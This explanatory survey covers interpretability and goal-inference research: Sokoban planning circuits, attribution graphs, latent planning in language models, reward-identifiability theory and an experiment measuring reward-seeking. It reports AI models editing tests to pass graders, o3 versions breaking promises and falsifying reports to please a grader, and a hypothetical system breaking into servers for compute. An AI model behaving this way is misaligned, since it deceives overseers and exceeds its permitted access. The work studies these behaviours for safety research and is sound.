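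Most levels also require turns. Other kernels pass values from one direction's channel to another's, so that a path going right can continue downwards. These kernels have smaller weights than the ones for straight lines, so the network tends to turn a path only when it can't go straight.

The network uses a form of backtracking when a path reaches a wall. It puts a negative value there, and the same kernels that extend a path then carry that value back along it and erase its last few squares, which lets another route grow instead.

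Two paths may also conflict, for example if a box could go either right then down or down then right. The channels for different directions suppress one another at each square, so a small lead for one direction quickly grows until only that direction is left. Moves more than about ten steps away have separate channels, which this competition does not affect, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square now and another box down across it later.

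Finally, the agent's path channels copy the route of the box, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box to push it. They also add a route from the agent to the box. Other channels pick out the first move on this route, which determines what the agent does.

### Interventions that test the account

Taufeeque and colleagues tested each part of this account by changing the network. In one experiment, they erased what a set of channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting those channels respond normally to the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

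They also edited the channels to change the agent's next action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent's own channels. The second figure is lower partly because those channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. The same edits made with probes worked in 82.5% and 20.7% of cases. According to the researchers, the probes had also given weight to channels that merely vary with the plan, which reduced success much more for the agent's own path than for the boxes.

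Other experiments changed the kernels or the values they pass on:

- With the connections between the "box down" and "box right" channels removed, two competing paths both stayed active.
- With the negative values at a wall made positive, the network did not backtrack and planned a path straight through the wall.
- With the kernels that maintain the hidden state strengthened by a fifth, the network solved zigzag mazes of up to 25 × 25 squares. Without this change, it failed on any larger than 15 × 15, because the values faded along a long path.

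The researchers repeated the backtracking test on levels from a set of 512. The change stopped the network from erasing the path in 85.1% of cases when made in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% when made in the channels for imminent moves. The researchers suggest that negative values in the channels for imminent moves also have other functions, such as settling conflicts. This is plausible, but the account of backtracking is still much less certain for imminent moves.

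The network seems to favour whichever path connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with a 7-square route and a 13-square route, and wrote both into the hidden state with the last two squares of each missing. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter one, it chose the shorter. Short paths normally connect first because each kernel extends a path by only one square at a time, so the network gets short routes without comparing their lengths. Someone who saw only the agent's behaviour would probably infer that it is trying to keep routes short, because it loses 0.1 points per step and usually takes the shortest route.

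Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four more networks they trained from different random starting points. But they studied only one design and one game. They also cannot explain some of the network's behaviour, including how it decides when to switch from one box to another and why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

This kind of research takes a lot of skilled work, but AI agents can now do some of it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of agents a trained Sokoban network and the question Bush and colleagues had asked about it, but not their results. The agents recovered 75.8% of the findings on average. They were best at finding information with probes and worse at interventions and explanations, and they did not discover that the network searches from both ends.

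### Attribution graphs

The Sokoban network is unusually easy to read because each of its channels is laid out like the board. A language model has no such layout, and one of its artificial neurons may respond to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) address this by replacing the model's hard-to-read parts with features and drawing a graph of how the features affect one another.

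A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each of its layers has two main parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each token. Building an attribution graph takes five steps:

1. The researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the neuron blocks. It has millions of features, but a penalty during training keeps all except a few inactive at any one time.
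2. They label features by looking at the texts that activate them most. A feature that responds to mentions of Texas, for example, gets the label "Texas".
3. For one particular prompt, they put the features in place of the neurons. They add "error nodes" to make up for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and they freeze the attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.
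4. They draw an arrow from each active feature to every later feature that it affects directly. The weight of the arrow is the activation of the first feature multiplied by the strength of the connection.
5. They remove the least important features and arrows and group similar features by hand. Removing them makes the number of features about ten times smaller, at the cost of about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.

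In symbols, the weight of the arrow from feature s to feature t is:

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

If the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 0.5, the arrow between them has a weight of 2. The total input to "say Austin" is the sum of the weights of all the arrows leading into it. Arrows can also have negative weights, which means one feature suppresses another.

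*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin". It also had a direct arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

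Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by changing features in the original. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as the two-step path predicts.

Unlike the policy graphs of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, this method does not require anyone to list possible goals in advance. Lindsey and colleagues consider this its main advantage. One of their guesses proved wrong when they studied how the model writes poetry.

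### The carrot and the rabbit

The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because a language model produces one token at a time, the researchers expected it to write most of the line before choosing a final word that rhymed and made sense.

Instead, the graph showed that the model had candidates for the last word of the second line before it began writing that line. The "it" at the end of the first line activated features for words that rhyme with "it". These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the next token, the line break. The "rabbit" features then contributed to the model choosing "rabbit" to end the second line.

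They also influenced the words in between. When Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "like", they found that the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, and those had promoted "like". As a goal tree, this has three levels:

- Rhyme with "grab it" (OR)
  - End the line with "rabbit"
    - Write "like", to lead up to it
  - End the line with "habit"

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to lead naturally to it. They also took a feature for "green" from another poem and activated it in place of "rabbit" and "habit". This made "green" more likely as the last word when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at any other token.

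They then activated "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the line ended with the word they had activated, and the rest of the line usually changed to suit it. One poem began with moonlight, and its second line was originally about a "peaceful night". With "green" activated, the model wrote about a meadow, and with "rabbit" activated, it wrote about moonlight on the path of "a lone white rabbit".

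This is good evidence that the model wrote "like" because of the word it planned to end the line with. A log of its output could not have shown this. It is less clear how often the model plans this way, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the features may not have captured the plan.

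### Where attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those examples capture only a small part of what the model was doing.

The most serious limitation is that the graphs take the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model correctly continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this answer, but not why the model attended to that word. The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but left out how the model identified 1945 as correct. If an agent chose between several plans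 in a similar way, the graph might show which plan it chose but not why.

Error nodes cause another kind of gap, because nothing leads into them and nobody can interpret them. In one test, a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

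A graph also includes only active features, but sometimes the explanation is that a feature was inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and a familiar name can switch them off. If the model then makes something up about that person, those features being inactive is part of the explanation, but the graph omits them unless someone thinks to add them.

Finally, the substitute may not work the same way as the original. The best substitute for a small research model chose the same next token as the original in only half of cases before it was corrected for a particular prompt. The corrections make the outputs match exactly, but the mechanisms might still differ. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. The correlation was 0.72, high enough to make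 the graphs a useful source of hypotheses. When the researchers changed the activations in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but increasingly different in later layers.

For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method for safety audits. They think it would probably miss important computations, so a graph that shows no hidden goal is only weak evidence that the model doesn't have one. Each graph also describes only one prompt, whereas the Sokoban kernels do the same thing on every board.

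### Forward and backward planning

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of open-weights models, which anyone can download. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) decided what would count as a plan, then used these tools to study planning in models of different sizes.

They define latent planning, which is planning that the model does not write down, by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a particular word or concept, and this representation must do both of the following:

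1. **Forward planning.** It causes the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later.
2. **Backward planning.** It also causes the model to produce earlier words that lead up to it.

Even the first condition requires more than a successful probe. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later numbers from its activations, but counting in twos doesn't take a plan. For the same reason, decoding an agent's coming moves with a probe, as Arghal and colleagues tried to do with their maze agent, doesn't establish either condition. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise applies its stricter label only to representations that pass an activation patching test.

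The second condition excludes cases in which the model represents the answer early but does not use it to choose the words that lead up to it. When a model is given "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so it does not choose "is" in order to reach "Austin". In the rabbit example, by contrast, the planned word affected the choice of "like".

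### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple test of both conditions. If a model has to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the obvious answer is "an accountant". The model has to write the article first, but the right article depends on the noun. A model that writes "an" because it is going to write "accountant" is planning one word ahead.

Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". Claude 4 Sonnet generated the descriptions, and the researchers filtered them by hand and rewrote them where necessary. They tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. For each article, they measured recall, the share of cases in which the model chose that article when it was correct:

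| Model size (parameters) | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Above 0.8 | 0, because they never chose "an" |
| 4 and 8 billion | Above 0.8 | In between, and higher for the larger model |
| 14 billion | Above 0.8 | Above 0.8 |

Only the "an" column is informative, since a model can score well on "a" by always choosing the more common article. When the researchers supplied the correct article, even the smallest models produced the expected noun in most cases, so the smaller models' failures were not simply due to an inability to produce the noun.

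The attribution graphs for the 14-billion-parameter model suggested that the description activated features for "accountant" before the model had written anything, and that these in turn activated features that promote "an". The model then wrote the correct article, "an".

To test this, the researchers wrote a program that found the features for the expected noun in each example. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely in cases where a model had correctly chosen it. When a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying the features by five made it much more likely. The increase also worked in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, so these have part of the mechanism but do not use it reliably. When these models got "an" wrong, far fewer of the features for the noun were active than when they got it right.

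Neither intervention made much difference when the correct article was "a". The models seem to write "a" by default and to use the planned noun only when it requires "an". So the experiment shows planning for "an", but a correct "a" is not evidence of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested two less interesting explanations. They first checked whether changing randomly chosen features would have the same effect. Zeroing these features only occasionally made the correct article less likely, and boosting them did not make it more likely. To test whether "accountant" features promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together, they boosted the noun features again but held all the other features fixed. The benefit disappeared, and the boost did harm as often as good. The noun features must therefore work largely through other features, such as those that promote "an".

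The model might still be treating "an accountant" as one long word, in which case starting it would not be planning. The researchers address this objection with a second task, in which the model reads that there were five dogs and four left, and has to continue "Now there". The larger models correctly continued with "is 1", and boosting the features for "1" made "is" more likely here too. It is much less plausible that a model stores "is 1 dog" as a single word. Some smaller models wrote "there are 1 dog", which suggests that they could do the sum but did not use the result in time to choose the verb.

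The ability varies from task to task. The models did worse in Spanish, where the choice is between "el" and "la". Few features for the noun were active, and changing them had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen also found much less backward planning when the same models wrote rhyming couplets. They conclude that the models have no general planning mechanism, but learn to plan separately for common tasks where planning helps them predict text.

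These tests all concern plans for one particular word, so the researchers know where to start tracing. A hidden goal might affect many of an agent's actions without appearing as a word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a broader action, such as refusing a request, but they note that few researchers have tried this.

Hanna and Ameisen also hypothesize that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output may plan more, but they did not test this. In ordinary training on text, a model that chooses the wrong article is still given the correct one before it has to predict the noun, so it has little to gain from planning. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, so it may be under more pressure to plan. The largest model they studied is also far smaller than the leading models of late 2026,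 so their results give little idea of how far ahead those models plan.

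## Whether the evidence can single out one goal

A planned word such as "rabbit" or "accountant" is easy to check, because the model eventually writes it. The goal at the top of a goal tree may never appear in the output, and several goals may fit the same evidence equally well, a problem called underdetermination. Researchers disagree about how much of it experiments can remove, and some doubt that there is one true goal to find.

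### Two assistants with the same record

Suppose that two coding assistants always help their users. The first has helping as its goal, while the second has the goal of getting a high score from a grader, the program that scores its work, and predicts that the grader will reward helpful answers. Their records are identical, and their goal trees differ only in the top node.

Bayes' rule shows how much an observer can learn from one more action:

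odds after = odds before × P(action | wants a high score) / P(action | wants to help)

If both assistants fix a bug properly 95% of the time, the fraction is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so the odds stay the same however many tasks like this we observe.

To tell the two goals apart, the observer needs a situation in which they favour different actions. Suppose the grader checks only whether the code passes its tests, and the easiest way to pass is to edit the tests. The assistant that wants to help might do this 5% of the time, and the one that wants a high score 90% of the time. If an assistant edits the tests, the odds that it wants a high score go up by a factor of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18.

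Even then, the observer has to consider what the assistant believes. An assistant that wants a high score would leave the tests alone if it thought the grader was checking for edits.

### Why behaviour fits several goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function, which gives the reward for each state, from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why behaviour in a single environment cannot determine this function:

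- A constant reward fits every record, as Jørgensen and colleagues also pointed out.
- Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which actions are best. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
- Two functions that are not equivalent may still favour the same actions in the environment where researchers observed the agent.

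Constant rewards and changes of scale are fairly harmless. Goals that happen to favour the same actions are a more serious problem, but Amin and Singh prove that experiments can solve it. If researchers can freely change the effects of the agent's actions, they need only a small number of environments to learn as much about the reward function as behaviour can reveal.

The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally. Arghal and colleagues add that identifying a goal this way requires the agent to see the whole situation and generalise perfectly to new environments. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language agents.

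Uncertainty about an agent's beliefs makes it even harder to single out one goal. The agent that passed a nearby café may have done so only because it believed the café was closed. We are often unsure about both the goals and the beliefs of a language model, which leaves its intentions "very underdetermined", according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). For example, Arghal and colleagues gave their maze agent two equally short routes to the exit, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It may have had a goal of collecting keys, or it may have believed it would need this one.

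Even an observer who knows the goal may not be able to predict what the agent will do. In an example from *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and wants as many patients as possible to do well. Treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 40%. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different causal models fit all the existing data, but they give opposite advice for these patients:

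| | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
|---|---|---|
| First causal model | 80% | 20% |
| Second causal model | 40% | 80% |

The AI could have learned either model, so we can't tell from its past choices which treatment it will pick. In other cases, past behaviour rules out some choices.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the narrower question of how well a given goal explains a system's behaviour. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions that assume the system is pursuing a particular utility function with predictions that assume it chooses at random.

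Because real agents make mistakes, the first prediction gives every option some probability, with higher probabilities for better options:

π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β × E[U | d, s])

Here s is what the system observes, d is its decision, and E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of that decision. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The number β measures how reliably the system picks the better option, and at β = 0 it chooses at random. For any given level of success, the formula gives the most random policy that achieves it, which requires assuming as little as possible about the system. The name comes from entropy, which is a measure of randomness.

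For one decision with n options, the measure is:

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

The average is over what the system actually does, and the logarithms are natural. If there are several decisions, their terms are added inside the average.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1, and missing it is worth −1. The calculation has three steps:

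1. The best value of β is the one that predicts a move towards the cheese 80% of the time. This is β = log 2, or about 0.69.
2. With this β, the average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For random choice, it is log 0.5 = −0.69.
3. MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

The score measures the evidence for the goal over random choice. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. With a score of 0.19, each decision typically multiplies the odds in favor of the goal by about 1.2, and 20 decisions multiply them by about 47.

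### What MEG says about which goal

A high MEG score is evidence against random choice, but not against other goals. If helping the user and pleasing the grader have the same utility in every recorded situation, both goals give the same predictions and the same score. MacDermott and colleagues say they measure the extent to which a system pursues a goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer which goal it pursues.

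A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because β can be negative. The researchers note that giving such mice a negative score would be a simple fix. Separating means from ends is harder. They prove that, when scores are taken over all possible utility functions, a system that can affect an outcome only through some intermediate result scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the outcome. An instrumental goal can therefore look at least as much like the system's goal as the outcome it serves.

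The best-scoring goal may also be wrong. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. The researchers widened the goal area from one square to as many as four. As the task became easier, the agent's score for its actual goal fell, because success was weaker evidence that it was trying. But the highest score among a wide range of possible goals stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so "reach these particular squares" predicted its behaviour better than the goal it had been given.

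The score also depends on which outcomes researchers consider. If they allow any utility function over a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. But a system may also score low because it is pursuing an outcome the researchers didn't consider.

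### The sceptical case

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They begin with three variations on the mouse example:

- **No cheese.** A mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good, so looking for cheese is indistinguishable from wandering at random.
- **The cheese-craving stone.** A stone cannot move, so doing nothing is the best it can do to get cheese.
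- **The black hole collector.** A mouse will end up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so any movement is optimal for a mouse that wants to reach one.

MEG scores all three cases zero because no option is better than another. Rajcic and Søgaard reply to the first case that zero is also the highest score possible there. They are right, so the score can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese but can't get any from a mouse that doesn't care. But the two mice would behave differently if someone added cheese, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves consider such problems technical and easy to fix.

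Their conceptual objections are harder to answer. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, legal ownership of the cheese, or just to stop being hungry. However precisely observers describe a goal, they can always add another condition and get a different goal that fits the same behaviour. Experiments can distinguish some of these goals, for example by replacing the cheese with another food, but nobody can test every possible distinction.

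Rajcic and Søgaard also object that behavioural measures such as MEG tacitly assume a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice are competing for the same cheese and watching each other, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes goals difficult to measure in many real settings, though it doesn't show that the mice have no goals.

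Methods that look inside a system assume that a goal corresponds to a recognisable internal state. Rajcic and Søgaard give several reasons to doubt this:

- Different systems may pursue the same goal through very different computations.
- Part of the goal may lie outside the system. A mouse could learn to find cheese while representing it only as "something yellow".
- The system may not represent the goal at all. They cite research in which the brains of mice tracked progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of its goal.

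They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained probes to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking inside networks, because these probes read only the raw weights, while the probes that found plans in the Sokoban network read its activations as it played.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They suggest that researchers instead simulate many agents interacting in realistic settings and study how goal-directed behaviour arises. This would avoid defining each agent's goals, but they acknowledge that today's simulations would become less relevant if people used AI agents differently in future.

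### One fixed goal or several

The search for a single goal also assumes that the system has the same goal in every context. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished online dialogue, distinguishes a system like this from one that can also pursue goals capably, but whose goal, if any, depends on the context.

The participants discuss whether an AI system that can complete a six-month research project would break into a server if it needed more computing power. A system whose goal is to finish the project by any means might do so. One participant argues that a system could instead have learned to do research roughly the way people do. It might know how to break into the server but never consider this as a way to finish the project. It might also plan ahead when playing chess but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard.

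The other participant replies that original research constantly requires noticing what is missing and finding a way to get it. A system that has practised this in thousands of situations would probably do it in new ones too. Many parts of an original project would differ more from its training than getting access to a server does. The first participant cannot refute this, but is not convinced that our intuitions about what is "different" are a good guide to how a trained system will generalise.

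A system that pursues one goal everywhere and a system whose goals depend on context could leave the same record if researchers only observe them doing ordinary research. The difference matters for representing them, because the second system needs a different goal tree for each context and a description of what makes it switch. It also matters for safety, because the first system has more reason to seize resources.

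### Prediction and intervention

Defenders of goal attribution can accept that there may be no single true goal. On Dennett's view, a goal is useful if it helps us predict behaviour, which is what MEG measures. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this position, as long as researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable.

But predicting behaviour in familiar situations is not enough for safety. "It wants to help" and "it wants a high score" are equally good predictors until the grader rewards something harmful. Researchers can try to tell two such goals apart by creating a situation where their predictions differ. If no such situation is possible, the difference between the goals has no practical consequences.

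MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions could distinguish a system's real goals from ones that fit its behaviour only in familiar conditions. Mechanised causal graphs and structural final models already rely on experiments of this kind, but researchers have mostly used them on toy examples.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) carried out such an intervention on large language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. A longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the details. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards.

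The simplest experiment would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. One prompt asked a model for an odd number but included data showing that a grader would reward an even one, and the model answered 4. More suspicious models may treat such a prompt as a test and do what they think the real evaluator wants. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and sided with the user.

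The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through extra training:

1. They chose two incompatible behaviours, such as writing a loop in Python or using a list comprehension, a compact way to do the same thing.
2. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In these, the grader rewards comprehensions and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers loops. There were about 4,600 documents for each party.
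3. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used comprehensions.

The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI system acting on it, because the model might simply imitate that system. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = rate when the grader rewards the behaviour and the other party opposes it − rate when these preferences are reversed

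Opposing preferences are necessary because a model may assume that different parties agree. An early trial used a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership would want them too.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for two copies, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

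### Results for o3

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader in minor choices of coding style. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was between other parties. This makes it unlikely that the later versions had simply become better at learning from documents, because those choices should then have shifted too. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some others.

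The researchers also tested honesty in the earliest and latest versions. To finish a coding task, the model needed a restricted tool, but it could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table compares how often the two versions broke the promise with what four simple goals would predict:

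| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: please the grader | Often | Rarely | Positive |
| Goal: please the leadership | Rarely | Often | Negative |
| Goal: finish the task | Often | Often | About zero |
| Goal: keep promises | Rarely | Rarely | About zero |
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
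| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Of these four goals, only pleasing the grader fits the late version. Someone could have concluded from its 87% alone that its goal was to finish the task, or from its 9% alone that it was honest. The early version fits none of the four well. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, also showed a small gap for the early version and a large one for the late version.

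Højmark and colleagues also tested two open-weights models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, this training raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that specific way of cheating.

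### Goals the experiment does not separate

The experiment shows that the late version's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, but not why. The model might have wanted the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its values. The researchers' definition deliberately covers both. In a goal tree, "please the grader" could therefore be the top node or an instrumental goal below it. These could lead to very different behaviour if the grader no longer had power over the model.

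Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that other motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. The grader gap also reflects only the parties the researchers chose to compare. Something they did not test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have more influence than the grader.

The result also doesn't establish that the late version had one fixed goal. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and they tested mostly short programming tasks. A model might think about graders when writing code but not in ordinary conversation. All the evidence that reward-seeking grew during training comes from a single run, and the versions they tested hadn't received the safety training that a released model would get.

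The extra training might also have changed more than the intended beliefs. In the honesty test, the early version broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies cancels out such effects only if they are equally strong in both. A gap near zero would also be hard to interpret, because a model may learn a fact from the documents but fail to recall it during a complicated task. The researchers are also unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which might notice that someone has tampered with their beliefs.

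## Whether a plan found inside a model is used

A probe can sometimes predict what a language model will write several words ahead, but the model may never use the information that the probe detects. The prediction alone is therefore not enough to justify adding the future word to a goal tree as a goal, with the words before it as steps, because a link in such a tree implies that the goal helps to produce the step. Researchers disagree about how often models use this information, even when they study the same models.

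### Predictable without a plan

In Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that counts in twos, a probe can predict the later numbers from the current one. If the model has just written 6, it will write 14 four places later, because 6 + 4 × 2 = 14. The model only has to add 2 each time, so it may have no representation of 14 until it has written 12.

Interventions can also mislead researchers about whether a model has a plan. If a researcher overwrites the model's representation of 6 with one of 20, the model will write 28 four places later. The representation affects a later output, but it stands for the number the model has just written, not one it plans to write. To find a plan, researchers have to show that the activations they changed represent the future word or action, and not something earlier from which the model will compute it.

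Real models may also contain information about their future output that has little effect on it. Hanna and Ameisen gave several models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. Before each model had written anything, they used probes to predict which of four common animals it would choose. For Llama-3 8B, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer, where 1 is a perfect score.

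The researchers then replaced all the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the probes had read the animal, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change.

This doesn't rule out a plan, because the model could still use the rest of the original prompt. But Hanna and Ameisen think planning is unlikely here, because the words before the animal didn't lead up to it. For example, one story introduced "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious.

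### Three studies of rhyming couplets

Rhyming couplets are a better test, because the first line restricts how the second can end. A writer can choose the final word before starting the second line, or start writing and look back at the first line only when a rhyme is due. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have chosen "rabbit" before starting the second line. Three studies from 2026 looked for the same behaviour in open-weights models and came to different conclusions.

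**Steering 23 models.** Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They changed each model's activations at a single token near the end of the first line. To push a model from words like "sick" to words like "pain", they added this to the activations:

1.5 × (average activations for "pain" lines − average activations for "sick" lines)

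After a first line ending in "reddish brick", Gemma-2 9B normally continued, "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered toward a different rhyme, it tended to end the line with "sun and rain". Across ten groups of rhyming words, steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, and most switched to the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

To test whether the words in between set up the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line, which called for a rhyme, and the last word of the second. They then asked the model to complete what was left, "And stood for years, enduring every". All the models produced the original rhyming word more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyming word about as reliably as normal lines led to the old one. Maar and colleagues conclude that all these models plan, although the smaller ones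 do so more weakly.

Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models write a second line to rhyme with each of 985 first lines. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. Their attribution graphs suggest that the larger models begin the second line with little planning. Near the end, features for "almost at the end of a line" make the model look back at the first line and copy the sound of its ending. When the researchers boosted those features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon.

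The researchers also replaced the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features influence the final word.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, then had the model complete both while they kept steering it. The new rhyme was equally likely after either line, so the steered line did not seem to lead up to it any better. Without further steering, the model completed the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They conclude that these models plan forward in couplets but do little backward planning.

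**Patching the line break.** *Where's the Plan?* studied models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. It trained probes on activations at the line break to predict the final word of the second line, which came eight tokens later on average. These probes worked far better than probes that predicted eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, which did no better than guessing common words. In the largest model of each family, probes also worked clearly better at the line break than at the first token of the second line.

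The researchers then tested whether the models used this information. They gave a model a first line ending in "fright", but replaced its activations at one token with those from the same line ending in "fear". If the second line then rhymed with "fear", the replaced activations had influenced the rhyme. They used five pairs of lines and 20 completions for each. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the activations in every layer:

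| Model | Changed at the last word | Changed at the line break |
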